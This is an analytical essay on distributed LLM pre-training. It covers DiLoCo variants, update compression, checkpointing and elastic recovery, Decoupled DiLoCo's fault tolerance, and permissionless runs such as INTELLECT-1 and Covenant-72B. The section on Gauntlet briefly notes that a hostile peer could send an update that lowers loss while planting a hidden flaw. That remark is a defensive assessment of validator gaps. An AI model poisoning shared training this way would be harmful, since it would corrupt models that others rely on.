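Quantization uses fewer bits for each value. Streaming DiLoCo uses a 4-bit format with one bit for the sign and three for the exponent, so each value becomes plus or minus one of a few powers of two. A change of 0.07 would be sent as 0.0625, or one sixteenth. The learners quantize only the numbers they send. They compute their gradients and add up the incoming values in 32-bit arithmetic, which prevents the rounding errors from growing during the sum. Douillard and colleagues saw no loss of quality from the 4-bit format. Other researchers have gone down to one bit per value, though Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

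Sparsification leaves out most of the values in a learner's update and sends only the largest (top-k selection) or a random sample. With top-k selection, the message must also include the position of each value, so sending a quarter of the values saves less than three quarters of the traffic. In the Streaming DiLoCo tests, setting values to zero hurt the model much more than rounding them, and random selection hurt it most.

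Error feedback recovers some of the lost information. The learner stores the difference between what it computed and what it sent, then adds that difference to its next update. In the example above, the missing 0.0075 would carry over to the next round, and if the same weight kept moving the same way, the leftovers would eventually add up to enough to send. The streaming paper describes no such correction for the values it dropped, which may be one reason sparsification did badly there. DeMo, an optimizer from the company Nous Research, similarly sends large changes first and lets small ones accumulate until they pass a threshold.

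Developers can combine these techniques, because rare merging reduces the number of exchanges and compression reduces the size of each one. CocktailSGD applied quantization and sparsification together when adapting existing models of up to 20 billion parameters. MuLoCo adds both to DiLoCo and replaces AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the update across the directions of each weight matrix. SparseLoCo takes a similar approach, and Covenant AI is using it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

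### What the savings add up to

For Epoch AI's home lines, the improvement is very large but still insufficient. If the learners merged every 500 steps, 235,000 updates would need only 470 exchanges. At 8 days each, those exchanges would take a little under 11 years. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 32 would cut that to about 16 months.

A household could not be a learner for DeepSeek-V3 even with a much faster internet connection, because a learner holds the whole model in memory. Five sets of 671 billion numbers at 32 bits come to about 13 terabytes, which is more than any home computer can hold.

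Between data centers, the same methods work well. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 if each training step took 20 seconds. To keep the machines computing 95 percent of the time, data parallelism needed 687 gigabits per second. DiLoCo with 300 inner steps needed 28 gigabits per second, which a large company can easily rent. If the machines computed only half the time, DiLoCo needed 1.7 gigabits per second, still nearly 30 times the upload speed of a typical home. The DiLoCo figures are for the basic version, which sends the whole model at once.

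A smaller case shows how each technique contributes. Suppose a developer wants to train a model of 32 billion parameters across two sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 kilometers) apart. The sites are joined by a link of 25 gigabits per second, and each inner step takes one second.

| Method | Time to send one exchange | When the learners wait | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16 bits | 20 seconds | after every step | 5 percent |
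| DiLoCo, 16 bits | 20 seconds | after every 100 steps | 83 percent |
| DiLoCo, 4 bits | 5 seconds | after every 100 steps | 95 percent |
| Streaming DiLoCo, 4 bits, 8 fragments | 0.6 seconds per fragment | never, if sending overlaps with one step | nearly 100 percent |

Light takes at least 72 milliseconds to cover the distance. This delay hardly affects any row of the table, though the software would have to open many connections at once to use the link's full bandwidth. Data parallelism would do even worse with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size, because the steps would be shorter on the same hardware while the updates would be just as large.

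Two sites that far apart are on different continents and different power grids. Bandwidth is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was before 2023 for a developer who wants to place learners so that no single blackout can reach them all. The remaining drawback is lower model quality.

### More learners learn less per FLOP

Each learner takes its inner steps on its own batches, so the copies drift apart between merges. Averaging keeps what the learners have in common and shrinks what only one of them has learned. The more learners share a fixed amount of data, the less each one sees before a merge and the more is lost in averaging.

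Charles and colleagues measured the effect while holding the total data constant, which the 2023 experiment had not done when it varied the number of learners. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with one, two, four or eight learners and 30 inner steps per round. For every combination they searched for the best learning rates and batch size. They then fitted formulas to the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, where a full search would have taken too much compute. The table gives the final loss for some of these models.

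| Parameters | Data parallelism | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | not run |

DiLoCo with a single learner beat data parallelism at every model size. One learner has nothing to merge, so the gain must come from the outer step and its momentum. With two learners, DiLoCo matched or beat data parallelism once the model was large enough. With eight, it always did worse than data parallelism, but the gap shrank from 3.9 percent for the smallest model to 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion parameters.

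A gap of 1 percent in loss sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with scale that closing it takes a lot of compute. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, with N for the number of parameters:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

To offset the effect of M learners, a developer has to increase N by a factor of M^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about M^0.118. At 20 tokens per parameter, training data grows in proportion to N, so compute grows with the square of N and the compute penalty is about M^0.236. For eight learners, the penalty is a factor of 1.6, close to the 1.5 that Epoch AI derives from the same paper.

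The extra compute needed to train with more learners shrinks as the model grows. If the measured losses are converted into compute using the same slope, eight learners need 2.2 times as much compute as one to reach the same loss at 35 million parameters, 1.5 times as much at 550 million and 1.3 times as much at 2.4 billion. Ordinary data parallelism does slightly worse than a single DiLoCo learner, so at 2.4 billion parameters eight learners need only about 1.25 times as much compute as ordinary data parallelism.

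Epoch AI then extends its figure to 10,000 learners and arrives at a sixfold penalty, which it calls a naive estimate. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in learners multiplies the cost by 1.5. Going from 1 to 10,000 takes 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. The same extrapolation from other starting points gives quite different results:

| Starting point | Penalty at 8 learners | Extrapolated to 10,000 learners |
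|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's reading | 1.5× | 6× |
| Fitted formula, all model sizes | 1.6× | 9× |
| Measured at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.3× | 3.7× |
| Measured at 35 million parameters | 2.2× | 34× |

So 6 is a reasonable but rough middle value. The row for 2.4 billion parameters is probably the most relevant to large models, and going by that row, Epoch AI's estimate would be too pessimistic.

The penalty may not keep shrinking, however. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of learners. According to the curve for four learners, they should have caught up with data parallelism at about 4 billion parameters. In the runs, they were still 0.27 percent behind at 4 billion and 0.29 percent behind at 10 billion, slightly more than the 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion. The runs at 4 and 10 billion used predicted settings instead of a full search, which may explain the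 difference, or the gap may have stopped closing.

The shape of the formula is also in doubt. Charles and colleagues tried four versions, and the one that best predicted held-out results has the number of learners inside the exponent of N. It gives nearly the same answers as the simple version up to eight learners, but very different ones beyond that. If I match it roughly to the measured gap at 2.4 billion parameters and leave out its constant term, larger models would stop being better than smaller ones at around 1,000 learners. This is not a forecast, but it shows that experiments with at most eight learners cannot determine how well training would work with 10,000.

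The experiments also merged every 30 steps, while slow links call for 100 or more. In further tests with up to 300 inner steps, the loss rose with the length of the round, though less so for larger models. In a network of thousands of learners on slow links, both the number of learners and the long rounds would raise the loss, and the experiments did not measure the combined effect. Each learner's batch would also be small. If 10,000 learners divided DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each would have 6,300 tokens per step, or about three of the 2,048-token sequences that Charles and colleagues used.

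However, DiLoCo can use a larger total batch, whereas data parallelism lost quality quickly when the researchers enlarged its batch. In the fitted formulas, DiLoCo's best total batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of learners, so eight learners work best with a batch about twice as large as one learner's. A larger batch means fewer sequential steps, so the run is shorter and needs fewer merges. This helps a developer who has plenty of machines but little time, even if some of the computation is wasted.

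A developer who wants to survive power cuts needs only one learner per site, not 10,000. Judging by the 10-billion-parameter runs, training across two or three large sites would lose almost no efficiency. For the 23 sites in Epoch AI's gas-plant example, extrapolations from the 2.4-billion-parameter results and from the fitted formula suggest that training would take 1.6 to 2.1 times as much compute. Synchronous training over dedicated fiber would lengthen that run by less than 5 percent. With 10 gigawatts of machines, fiber is by far the cheaper choice. DiLoCo makes more sense where a developer has few sites or cannot get fiber between them.

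## Keeping a training run going when a site drops out

In both synchronous training and DiLoCo, a power cut at one site also stops training at the others unless the developer has prepared for it. Even a short outage delays training for longer than the power was off, because the machines have to restart and repeat unsaved work.

### Checkpoints and restarts

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a run needs to resume, mainly the weights and the optimizer's running averages. After a failure, the machines load the latest checkpoint and repeat the steps they had taken since. Frequent saving takes time away from training, while rare saving means more repeated work. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* calculates the best compromise. If saving takes a time c, the machines save at intervals of t, and some part of the cluster fails once every F on average, then:

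share of time lost = c ÷ t + t ÷ 2F

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cF). Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 16,384 GPUs, and failures interrupted the run about every three hours. Epoch AI estimates that each save took 2.5 seconds, so the best interval was about 4 minutes, with a loss of about 2.1 percent. In practice, many developers save less often because checkpoints are very large and the storage network is often slower than the training network (*FFTrainer*, 2025).

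The formula leaves out the time a restart takes. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reading the checkpoint back takes 5 minutes, which would take up another 2.7 percent of Meta's run time. *SPARe* (2026) points out that once restarts become the main loss, developers need a formula that minimizes downtime instead of repeated work.

Restarts take longer in larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports restart times at Meta. Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. A full restart took up to 10 minutes. At the expected rate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, 10-minute restarts would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 percent.

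The 18-minute figure may be pessimistic. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes and spend 80 percent of its time training. Restarts work well enough in smaller clusters. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

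Developers can recover faster by keeping copies of the training state in other machines' memory and holding spare machines ready, as *PHOENIX* (2026) does. Epoch AI calculates that a few copies make losing all of them extremely unlikely, assuming machines fail independently. But a power cut erases every copy in the site's memory and switches off the spares too. Epoch AI therefore says power outages call for checkpoints in remote storage.

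A checkpoint for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 holds the weights and two running averages, which come to about 8 terabytes at 32 bits per number. Sending it to another site over a 10-gigabit-per-second line takes nearly two hours, so the remote copy would always be at least that old. With data parallelism across sites, the other sites already have up-to-date copies.

### Continuing on fewer machines

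Elastic training uses those copies to continue when some machines fail. The software removes the failed machines from the run, and the others carry on with a smaller batch. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way on several groups of 8,960 TPU chips in multiple data centers. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more without elasticity. The run kept about 97 percent of its speed while the failed part recovered, which implies that a typical failure removed only about a thirtieth of the machines.

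Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, but the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to reconfiguration and half to rare cases in which elasticity failed. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report adds that about 4.5 percent of the computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging, so about 89 percent of the time went into steps that Google kept. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run, compared with 93 percent for Gemini 2.5.

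Meta's system divides the GPUs into replicas of several thousand, each inside one data center building. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops. To rejoin, the replica copies the current state from healthy GPUs while they train one more step. At the end of that step it contributes a gradient of zeros, receives the others' combined gradient and applies the same update, which leaves it with identical weights. In tests on 98,000 GPUs this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, and Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44 to 80 percent. They found no significant loss of model quality, but tested this on only 256 GPUs.

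### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Elastic training still requires all replicas to finish each step together. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo drops that requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes learners that train independently and a central program, the synchronizer, that holds the shared weights and the outer momentum. The model is split into 24 fragments, and the synchronizer merges one per step, so each fragment is merged every 24 steps.

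1. Each learner takes inner steps on its own data and never waits for the others. After every step, it reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until at least K learners have reported. This number is the minimum quorum. Most of the experiments set K to 1, so one working learner is enough to keep the run going.
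3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer, for a period called the grace window, so that slower learners can take part.
4. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported and combines the versions, giving more weight to learners that have done more work. An absent learner has a weight of zero.
5. It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment to the learners, which replace their own versions with it when it arrives.

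The learners keep training for two steps during this exchange, and the grace window has to fit into the time left after the quorum and data transfer. If a step takes 5 seconds, the exchange has 10 seconds. If the quorum takes 1 second and the data transfer 4, 5 seconds remain, and the synchronizer uses part of them as the grace window.

This short wait greatly affects quality. In one test, Google DeepMind ran eight learners on two generations of chips, with the slowest 18 percent behind the fastest and extra variation added. Waiting for all eight kept the chips doing useful work 84 percent of the time. With K = 1 and no grace window, that rose to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 without any idle time.

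The weight of each learner's contribution is:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose one learner has processed 240 million tokens in 24 steps, while another has lost a quarter of its chips and processed 180 million in the same 24 steps. Each learner's weight is its total tokens multiplied by its tokens per step, both in millions, which gives 240 × 10 = 2,400 for the first and 180 × 7.5 = 1,350 for the second. The second learner did 75 percent as much work but counts for only 56 percent as much, because its smaller batches gave noisier gradients.

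The number of learners also affects the size of the outer step. Their updates are nearly perpendicular, so a plain average of M updates is only about 1/√M as long as each one. If four of eight learners went offline, the average would grow from about 35 to 50 percent of the length of a single update. For most of the model, the synchronizer averages the updates' lengths and directions separately, which keeps the step about the same size however many learners take part.

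### How a learner comes back

After a short interruption, a learner can continue from its slightly outdated weights and receive newer fragments as usual. After a power cut, it must first wait for a timestamped fragment from the synchronizer. It then asks a healthy learner to send a copy of its own weights and optimizer state, which the healthy learner does once it has received the same timestamp. While the copy is on its way, the returning learner stores any new fragments and applies them afterward.

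The other learners keep training as long as the copy arrives within 24 steps. The copy is three times the size of the model, so a returning learner has to receive about four times as much data per step as usual. For a model with 671 billion parameters, at 16 bits per number and 20 seconds per step, that means about 90 gigabits per second instead of 22. On a slower link, one returning site can delay the others.

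### What the simulation measured

Google DeepMind simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. Each chip failed independently, once a year on average, and each failure took the chip's whole group, or slice, offline for a random length of time. The table gives the goodput, the share of the allotted machine time spent on useful training steps.

| Method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
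|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, no elasticity | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, charts useful work at 88 percent, against 27 percent for data parallelism. The chart omits elastic training, a stronger baseline that Google had already used for Gemini 2.5 and that reaches 58 percent in the simulation. Decoupled DiLoCo does about 1.5 times as much useful work as elastic training, compared with more than three times as much as data parallelism.

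The assumed failure rate is also high, and the paper calls it aggressive. The GPUs that trained Llama 3.1 each failed about once every 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. At that rate, it would take almost 7 million GPUs to produce as many failures as the 1.2 million simulated chips. Elastic training would lose much less in clusters of the size companies build today.

Decoupled DiLoCo did not noticeably reduce model quality in these tests. Google DeepMind trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using far fewer real chips than it simulated and shrinking the batches to mimic chip failures. With eight learners and the failure rate expected for 1.2 million chips, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism without failures. After further training, it scored lower on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) and higher on math (28.7 against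 23.8). The largest model in the comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so the tests don't show whether these results hold at the scale of leading models.

### A run across four regions

Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the links between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 16 bits per number, an average fragment of the model is about 1 gigabyte, which takes 4 seconds to send at 2 gigabits per second. Merging fit within the time of one training step, and the run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center.

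The announcement says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved the extra bandwidth a serious synchronous run would use. The more useful result is that distance hardly slowed the learners. Judging by their locations, the learners were probably on at least two of the country's three synchronous grids.

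The announcement's bandwidth chart comes from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model in eight data centers. Data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84, but only the second figure includes compression to 4 bits. Without compression, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 gigabits per second, still 60 times less than data parallelism. In *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (2026), Rich Miller, who covers the data center industry, expects the method to supplement the largest training clusters without replacing them. He writes that the tightest training loops for the largest models still need enormous dedicated facilities.

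### When a whole site or the synchronizer fails

Douillard says training continued when artificial failures removed entire learners, which later rejoined. He does not say how many failed at once or for how long. The goodput figures come from chips that failed independently, not from the loss of one or more whole sites. Google DeepMind does not report cutting off a site during the four-region run. The method should handle losing a site if each site is one learner, since K = 1 lets the rest continue, but that is an inference from the design.

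The synchronizer is a more serious gap. It runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) and is split into shards, one for each learner. If a learner fails, its shard is supposed to stay up and contribute a weight of zero. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* does not say which sites host the shards or what happens if one is lost. A shard in the same building as its learner would lose power too, and the remaining shards could not complete the all-reduce that merges the learners' updates unless the software dropped the missing shard. If all the shards were in one building, a power cut there would stop the merging for every site.

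The learners could keep taking inner steps, because the algorithm never makes them wait for the synchronizer, but their copies of the model would drift apart. For extreme failures, the paper's fallback is to restart from a checkpoint. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the synchronizer's machines batteries and generators, which would cost far less than backing up the AI chips, or by keeping a second synchronizer at another site.

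### Eight sites, one of them dark for five days

Suppose a developer splits a training run equally across eight sites and plans for it to take 100 days. On day 40, one site loses power for five days. If the run waits, the other seven sites sit idle and training finishes on day 105. Restarting and repeating lost steps adds only minutes or hours.

If the run continues, the seven sites complete 35 of the 40 site-days planned for those five days. Once the eighth site returns, all eight can make up the missing work in about 15 hours. The developer could instead stop on day 100 as planned and accept a model trained on 0.6 percent less data.

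| Outage | Run that waits ends on | Run that continues ends on |
|---|---|---|
| One site dark for 5 days | day 105 | day 100.6 |
| Four sites dark for the same 5 days | day 105 | day 102.5 |
| One site lost for good on day 50 | never, unless the developer restarts without it | day 107.1 |

The last column applies to elastic synchronous training as well as to Decoupled DiLoCo, as long as the software can remove whole sites and the synchronizer survives. A developer who already has fast fiber would therefore gain little from decoupling in one long power cut, and might even lose time. The 2.4-billion-parameter results of Charles and colleagues suggest that eight learners need about 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same quality. If so, the run would take 25 extra days to avoid a five-day wait. Decoupling is more attractive when failures come every few minutes.

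## Training over the internet with server-class machines

The methods for surviving outages described so far assume that one company owns all the machines. Several developers have instead trained models on servers that other people contributed, connected only by the ordinary internet. Each participant, or peer, can join or drop out at any time, and if anyone can take part, some peers may send useless or harmful updates. The best-documented of these runs used servers with eight data center GPUs each, so every peer could hold the whole model.

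### INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on 1 trillion tokens in October and November 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), 30 companies and individuals contributed servers with eight H100s each. The run began with four servers and grew to 14, or 112 GPUs, in up to eight data centers across North America, Europe and Asia.

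The peers used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps, which took about 38 minutes. They then merged their pseudo-gradients in a ring all-reduce at 8 bits per number, which cut the traffic 400-fold compared with sending 32-bit gradients at every step. The merge took longer as the ring grew wider:

| Where the peers were | Median time per merge | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
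| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

Distance explains little of the difference, because light circles the globe in a fraction of a second. The connections carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second and sometimes slowed for no apparent reason. Data moves around a ring of servers only as fast as the slowest link allows, so the software kept measuring the bandwidth between servers and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The private network that joined the servers also became a bottleneck between continents.

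To join, a new server copied the model and optimizer state from an active peer, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the other peers paused. Jaghouar and colleagues had also tried letting the other peers continue, with the new server contributing a pseudo-gradient of zeros at its first merge. That worked, but the new server's loss rose briefly afterward. Because new servers arrived only every few days, the developers accepted the pause.

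Each server sent a signal to a central store every two seconds, and the software removed any server that sent none for six seconds. If a server dropped out during a merge, the others tried again without it. The run coped well with single departures, but when 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, the developers went back to a checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues do not give the cause of the loss. At its peak the run had more servers than data centers, so some servers must have shared a building, and one power cut could have removed several of them.

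The finished model was ordinary for its size. It scored 37.5 percent on MMLU, a four-choice test of knowledge, which put it between the 7-billion-parameter (35.1) and 13-billion-parameter (46.9) versions of Meta's first LLaMA model, both trained on as many tokens. Epoch AI rates its overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model trained with a similar amount of compute.

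### Checking updates from strangers

Prime Intellect approved every contributor to INTELLECT-1. The team behind the company Covenant AI wanted to let anyone take part, so it needed a way to check the work. It built a system called Gauntlet on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how Gauntlet worked in a first run with a model of 1.2 billion parameters:

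1. A peer registers on the blockchain, opens its own storage space with a cloud provider and publishes the keys that let others read it.
2. The peer loads the current model and receives its own portion of the training data for that round.
3. The peer trains, compresses its update and writes it to its storage space before a deadline.
4. A validator, whose operator has put down tokens as a deposit, quickly checks that updates arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of each peer's parameters with its own copy of the model, to catch peers that have fallen out of step. Each failed check cuts the peer's score by a quarter.
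5. The validator picks a few peers at random (five per round in this run) and tests whether their updates improve the model.
6. The 15 peers with the highest scores count toward the merge. Every peer downloads their updates, averages them and applies the result.

The test in step 5 compares the model's loss L on a random sample of text before and after the validator applies one peer's update Δ:

loss score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

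The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a normal one, because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of 15. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer scores 0.002. A peer's scores vary from round to round even when it does nothing differently. The validator therefore ranks peers only against others tested in the same round, and turns the rankings into a long-term rating with OpenSkill, a system designed for multiplayer games.

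A dishonest peer could skip the training and upload a copy of another peer's update. To catch this, the validator tests each update on random text and on the data it assigned to that peer. A peer that did its own training should improve the model more on the assigned data. A copier has no such advantage, so its average result on this comparison stays near zero. The validator multiplies each peer's rating by that average, which reduces a copier's rating to almost zero.

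Payment grows with the square of the score. If two servers score 2 as one peer and would score 1 each as separate peers, they earn 4 shares together or 2 in total separately. The rule favors a few powerful peers over many weak ones, which helps training but discourages spreading it widely.

Gauntlet's defenses have gaps. The software scales all updates to the same size before averaging them, because a peer with a good rating could otherwise send one enormous update and damage the model before its score fell. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a single bad contribution can still get through, as can malicious behavior that the score does not detect. An update that lowered the loss on ordinary text while planting a hidden flaw would presumably pass. The simulations of the rating included one peer that processed twice as much data and another that had fallen three rounds behind, but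 no determined attacker. Epoch AI does not expect trust between participants to stop such runs from growing. That may be right for careless or lazy peers, but the simulations provide little evidence about hostile ones.

The checks also depend on every peer holding the same model. In an earlier version, Lidin and colleagues (2025) let the copies diverge, and the validator could not easily tell a bad update from one sent by a peer that was merely out of sync. Decoupled DiLoCo tolerates outages largely because it lets learners diverge, so combining it with open participation would be difficult.

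### How SparseLoCo shrinks an update

Covenant AI used Gauntlet again for Covenant-72B, a 72.7-billion-parameter model it presented in March 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that the model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 4.8e23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

At 32 bits per number, one pseudo-gradient for this model would take up 291 gigabytes. The peers instead sent about 2 gigabytes each, using a variant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. After 30 inner steps, peer m has its pseudo-gradient Δₘ, formed as in DiLoCo, and a store of leftovers eₘ from earlier rounds. It then computes:

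sₘ = Q(Top-k(βeₘ + Δₘ))

eₘ ← βeₘ + Δₘ − sₘ

Here sₘ is the update the peer sends. Top-k keeps only the largest values and Q rounds them. The factor β, which is 0.95, lets old leftovers fade. Every peer then averages the chosen updates and applies the same outer step:

θ ← θ − α × average of sₘ

Suppose one weight moved from 1.00 to 0.93 during the round and has a leftover of 0.02. The peer adds 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 to the new change of 0.07, which gives 0.089. If this is among the largest values, the peer might round it to 0.08, send that, and keep 0.009. Otherwise it sends nothing for this weight and keeps 0.089 for the next round.

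The outer step has no momentum, although momentum had been essential in DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, found that combining Top-k with DiLoCo's momentum gave poor results, even with leftovers carried over. They explain that the store of leftovers already acts as momentum, since both accumulate past changes. In their tests on a model of 512 million parameters, removing the momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87. The loss stayed at 2.76 when each learner kept its own momentum instead of sharing one and deleted the largest entries from it after every round, as SparseLoCo does with leftovers.

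The same tests compared SparseLoCo with other methods, using eight learners and 10 billion tokens. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo ran 15 inner steps between updates, while DeMo, the Nous Research optimizer, sends an update at every step.

| Method | Values sent | Total sent per learner | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | all | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | all | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 24 GB | 2.83 |
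| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched data parallelism while sending about a 900th of the data. The researchers tested their own method on a small model, so the results deserve some caution. Reducing the share of values sent from 3.12 to 0.78 percent raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.79. Covenant-72B sent 1.56 percent.

To choose the values, the software cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers, or 4,096 in all, and keeps the 64 largest in each. A block then takes up:

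64 × (2 bits for the value + 12 bits for its position) = 896 bits

Twelve bits are enough to number 4,096 positions. The full block would take 131,072 bits at 32 bits per number, so the compression is 146-fold. The model has about 17.8 million blocks, which comes to 15.9 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, per peer per round. Most of this data encodes positions. A more efficient code could in theory describe each position in about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues (2026) found that it added too much overhead.

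### How long the exchange took

Each round had 20 minutes of training followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, according to Lidin and colleagues (2026), so the GPUs spent about 94.5 percent of the time training. The figure for INTELLECT-1, which was trained across three continents, was 83 percent, even though that model was one-seventh the size.

The 70 seconds does not fit the bandwidth that Lidin and colleagues (2026) give, at most 110 megabits per second up and 500 down for each node. Uploading 15.9 gigabits at 110 megabits per second takes 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 megabits per second takes another 10 minutes. At those speeds the GPUs would have trained for only about 62 percent of the time. The numbers would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of the eight GPUs, but the paper does not say so. The peers probably had faster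 connections than the stated limits.

The download also grows with the number of peers, unlike the traffic in a ring all-reduce. Sparse updates from different peers keep different positions, so a sum passed around a ring would become less sparse with each peer's addition. Covenant's peers instead downloaded every chosen update in full. With 20 peers, each downloaded about 38 gigabytes per round. With about 73 peers, each would download 145 gigabytes, as much as an uncompressed 8-bit ring would carry. A much larger run would have to use fewer contributors per round or combine the updates in some other way.

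### Who the peers were

Covenant AI expected every peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, a data center chip newer than the H100. The weights and AdamW's running averages alone take up about 870 gigabytes, which rules out home computers. The peers used ordinary internet connections, and BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the setting as residential internet despite the hardware required.

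Gauntlet accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round and 16.9 on average, or about 135 B200s if each peer had the minimum number of GPUs. About seven more peers were usually active but not chosen, ready to replace any that dropped out. Participation was still lower than planned, and Covenant AI held the learning rate steady for 13,500 inner steps because the run needed more time to reach its token target.

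At least 70 different peer identities contributed over the run. Lidin and colleagues (2026) call this a lower bound on the number of participants, since an identity can change hands. But one person can also register several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate operators. They also don't report where the peers were, so the number of failure domains the run covered is unknown. Twenty peers renting servers in two data centers, for example, would cover only two sites.

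All the updates went through R2, Cloudflare's storage service. The peers therefore did not have to connect to one another directly, and every upload had a reliable timestamp. Cloudflare runs a global network, so a power cut in one city would be unlikely to stop the exchange. If the whole service failed, or Cloudflare closed the accounts, every merge would stop until the peers moved elsewhere. Lidin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this dependence on Cloudflare. The first Gauntlet run also relied on the validator with the largest deposit for the checkpoints and the list of chosen peers.

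### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues (2026) compare Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters, Meta's Llama 2 70B (released in July 2023) and K2 from the research group LLM360 (May 2024). Llama 2 70B was almost three years old and K2 almost two when Covenant AI published its results. The figures are percentages of correct answers, without any examples in the prompt.

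| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 (10B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
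| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |

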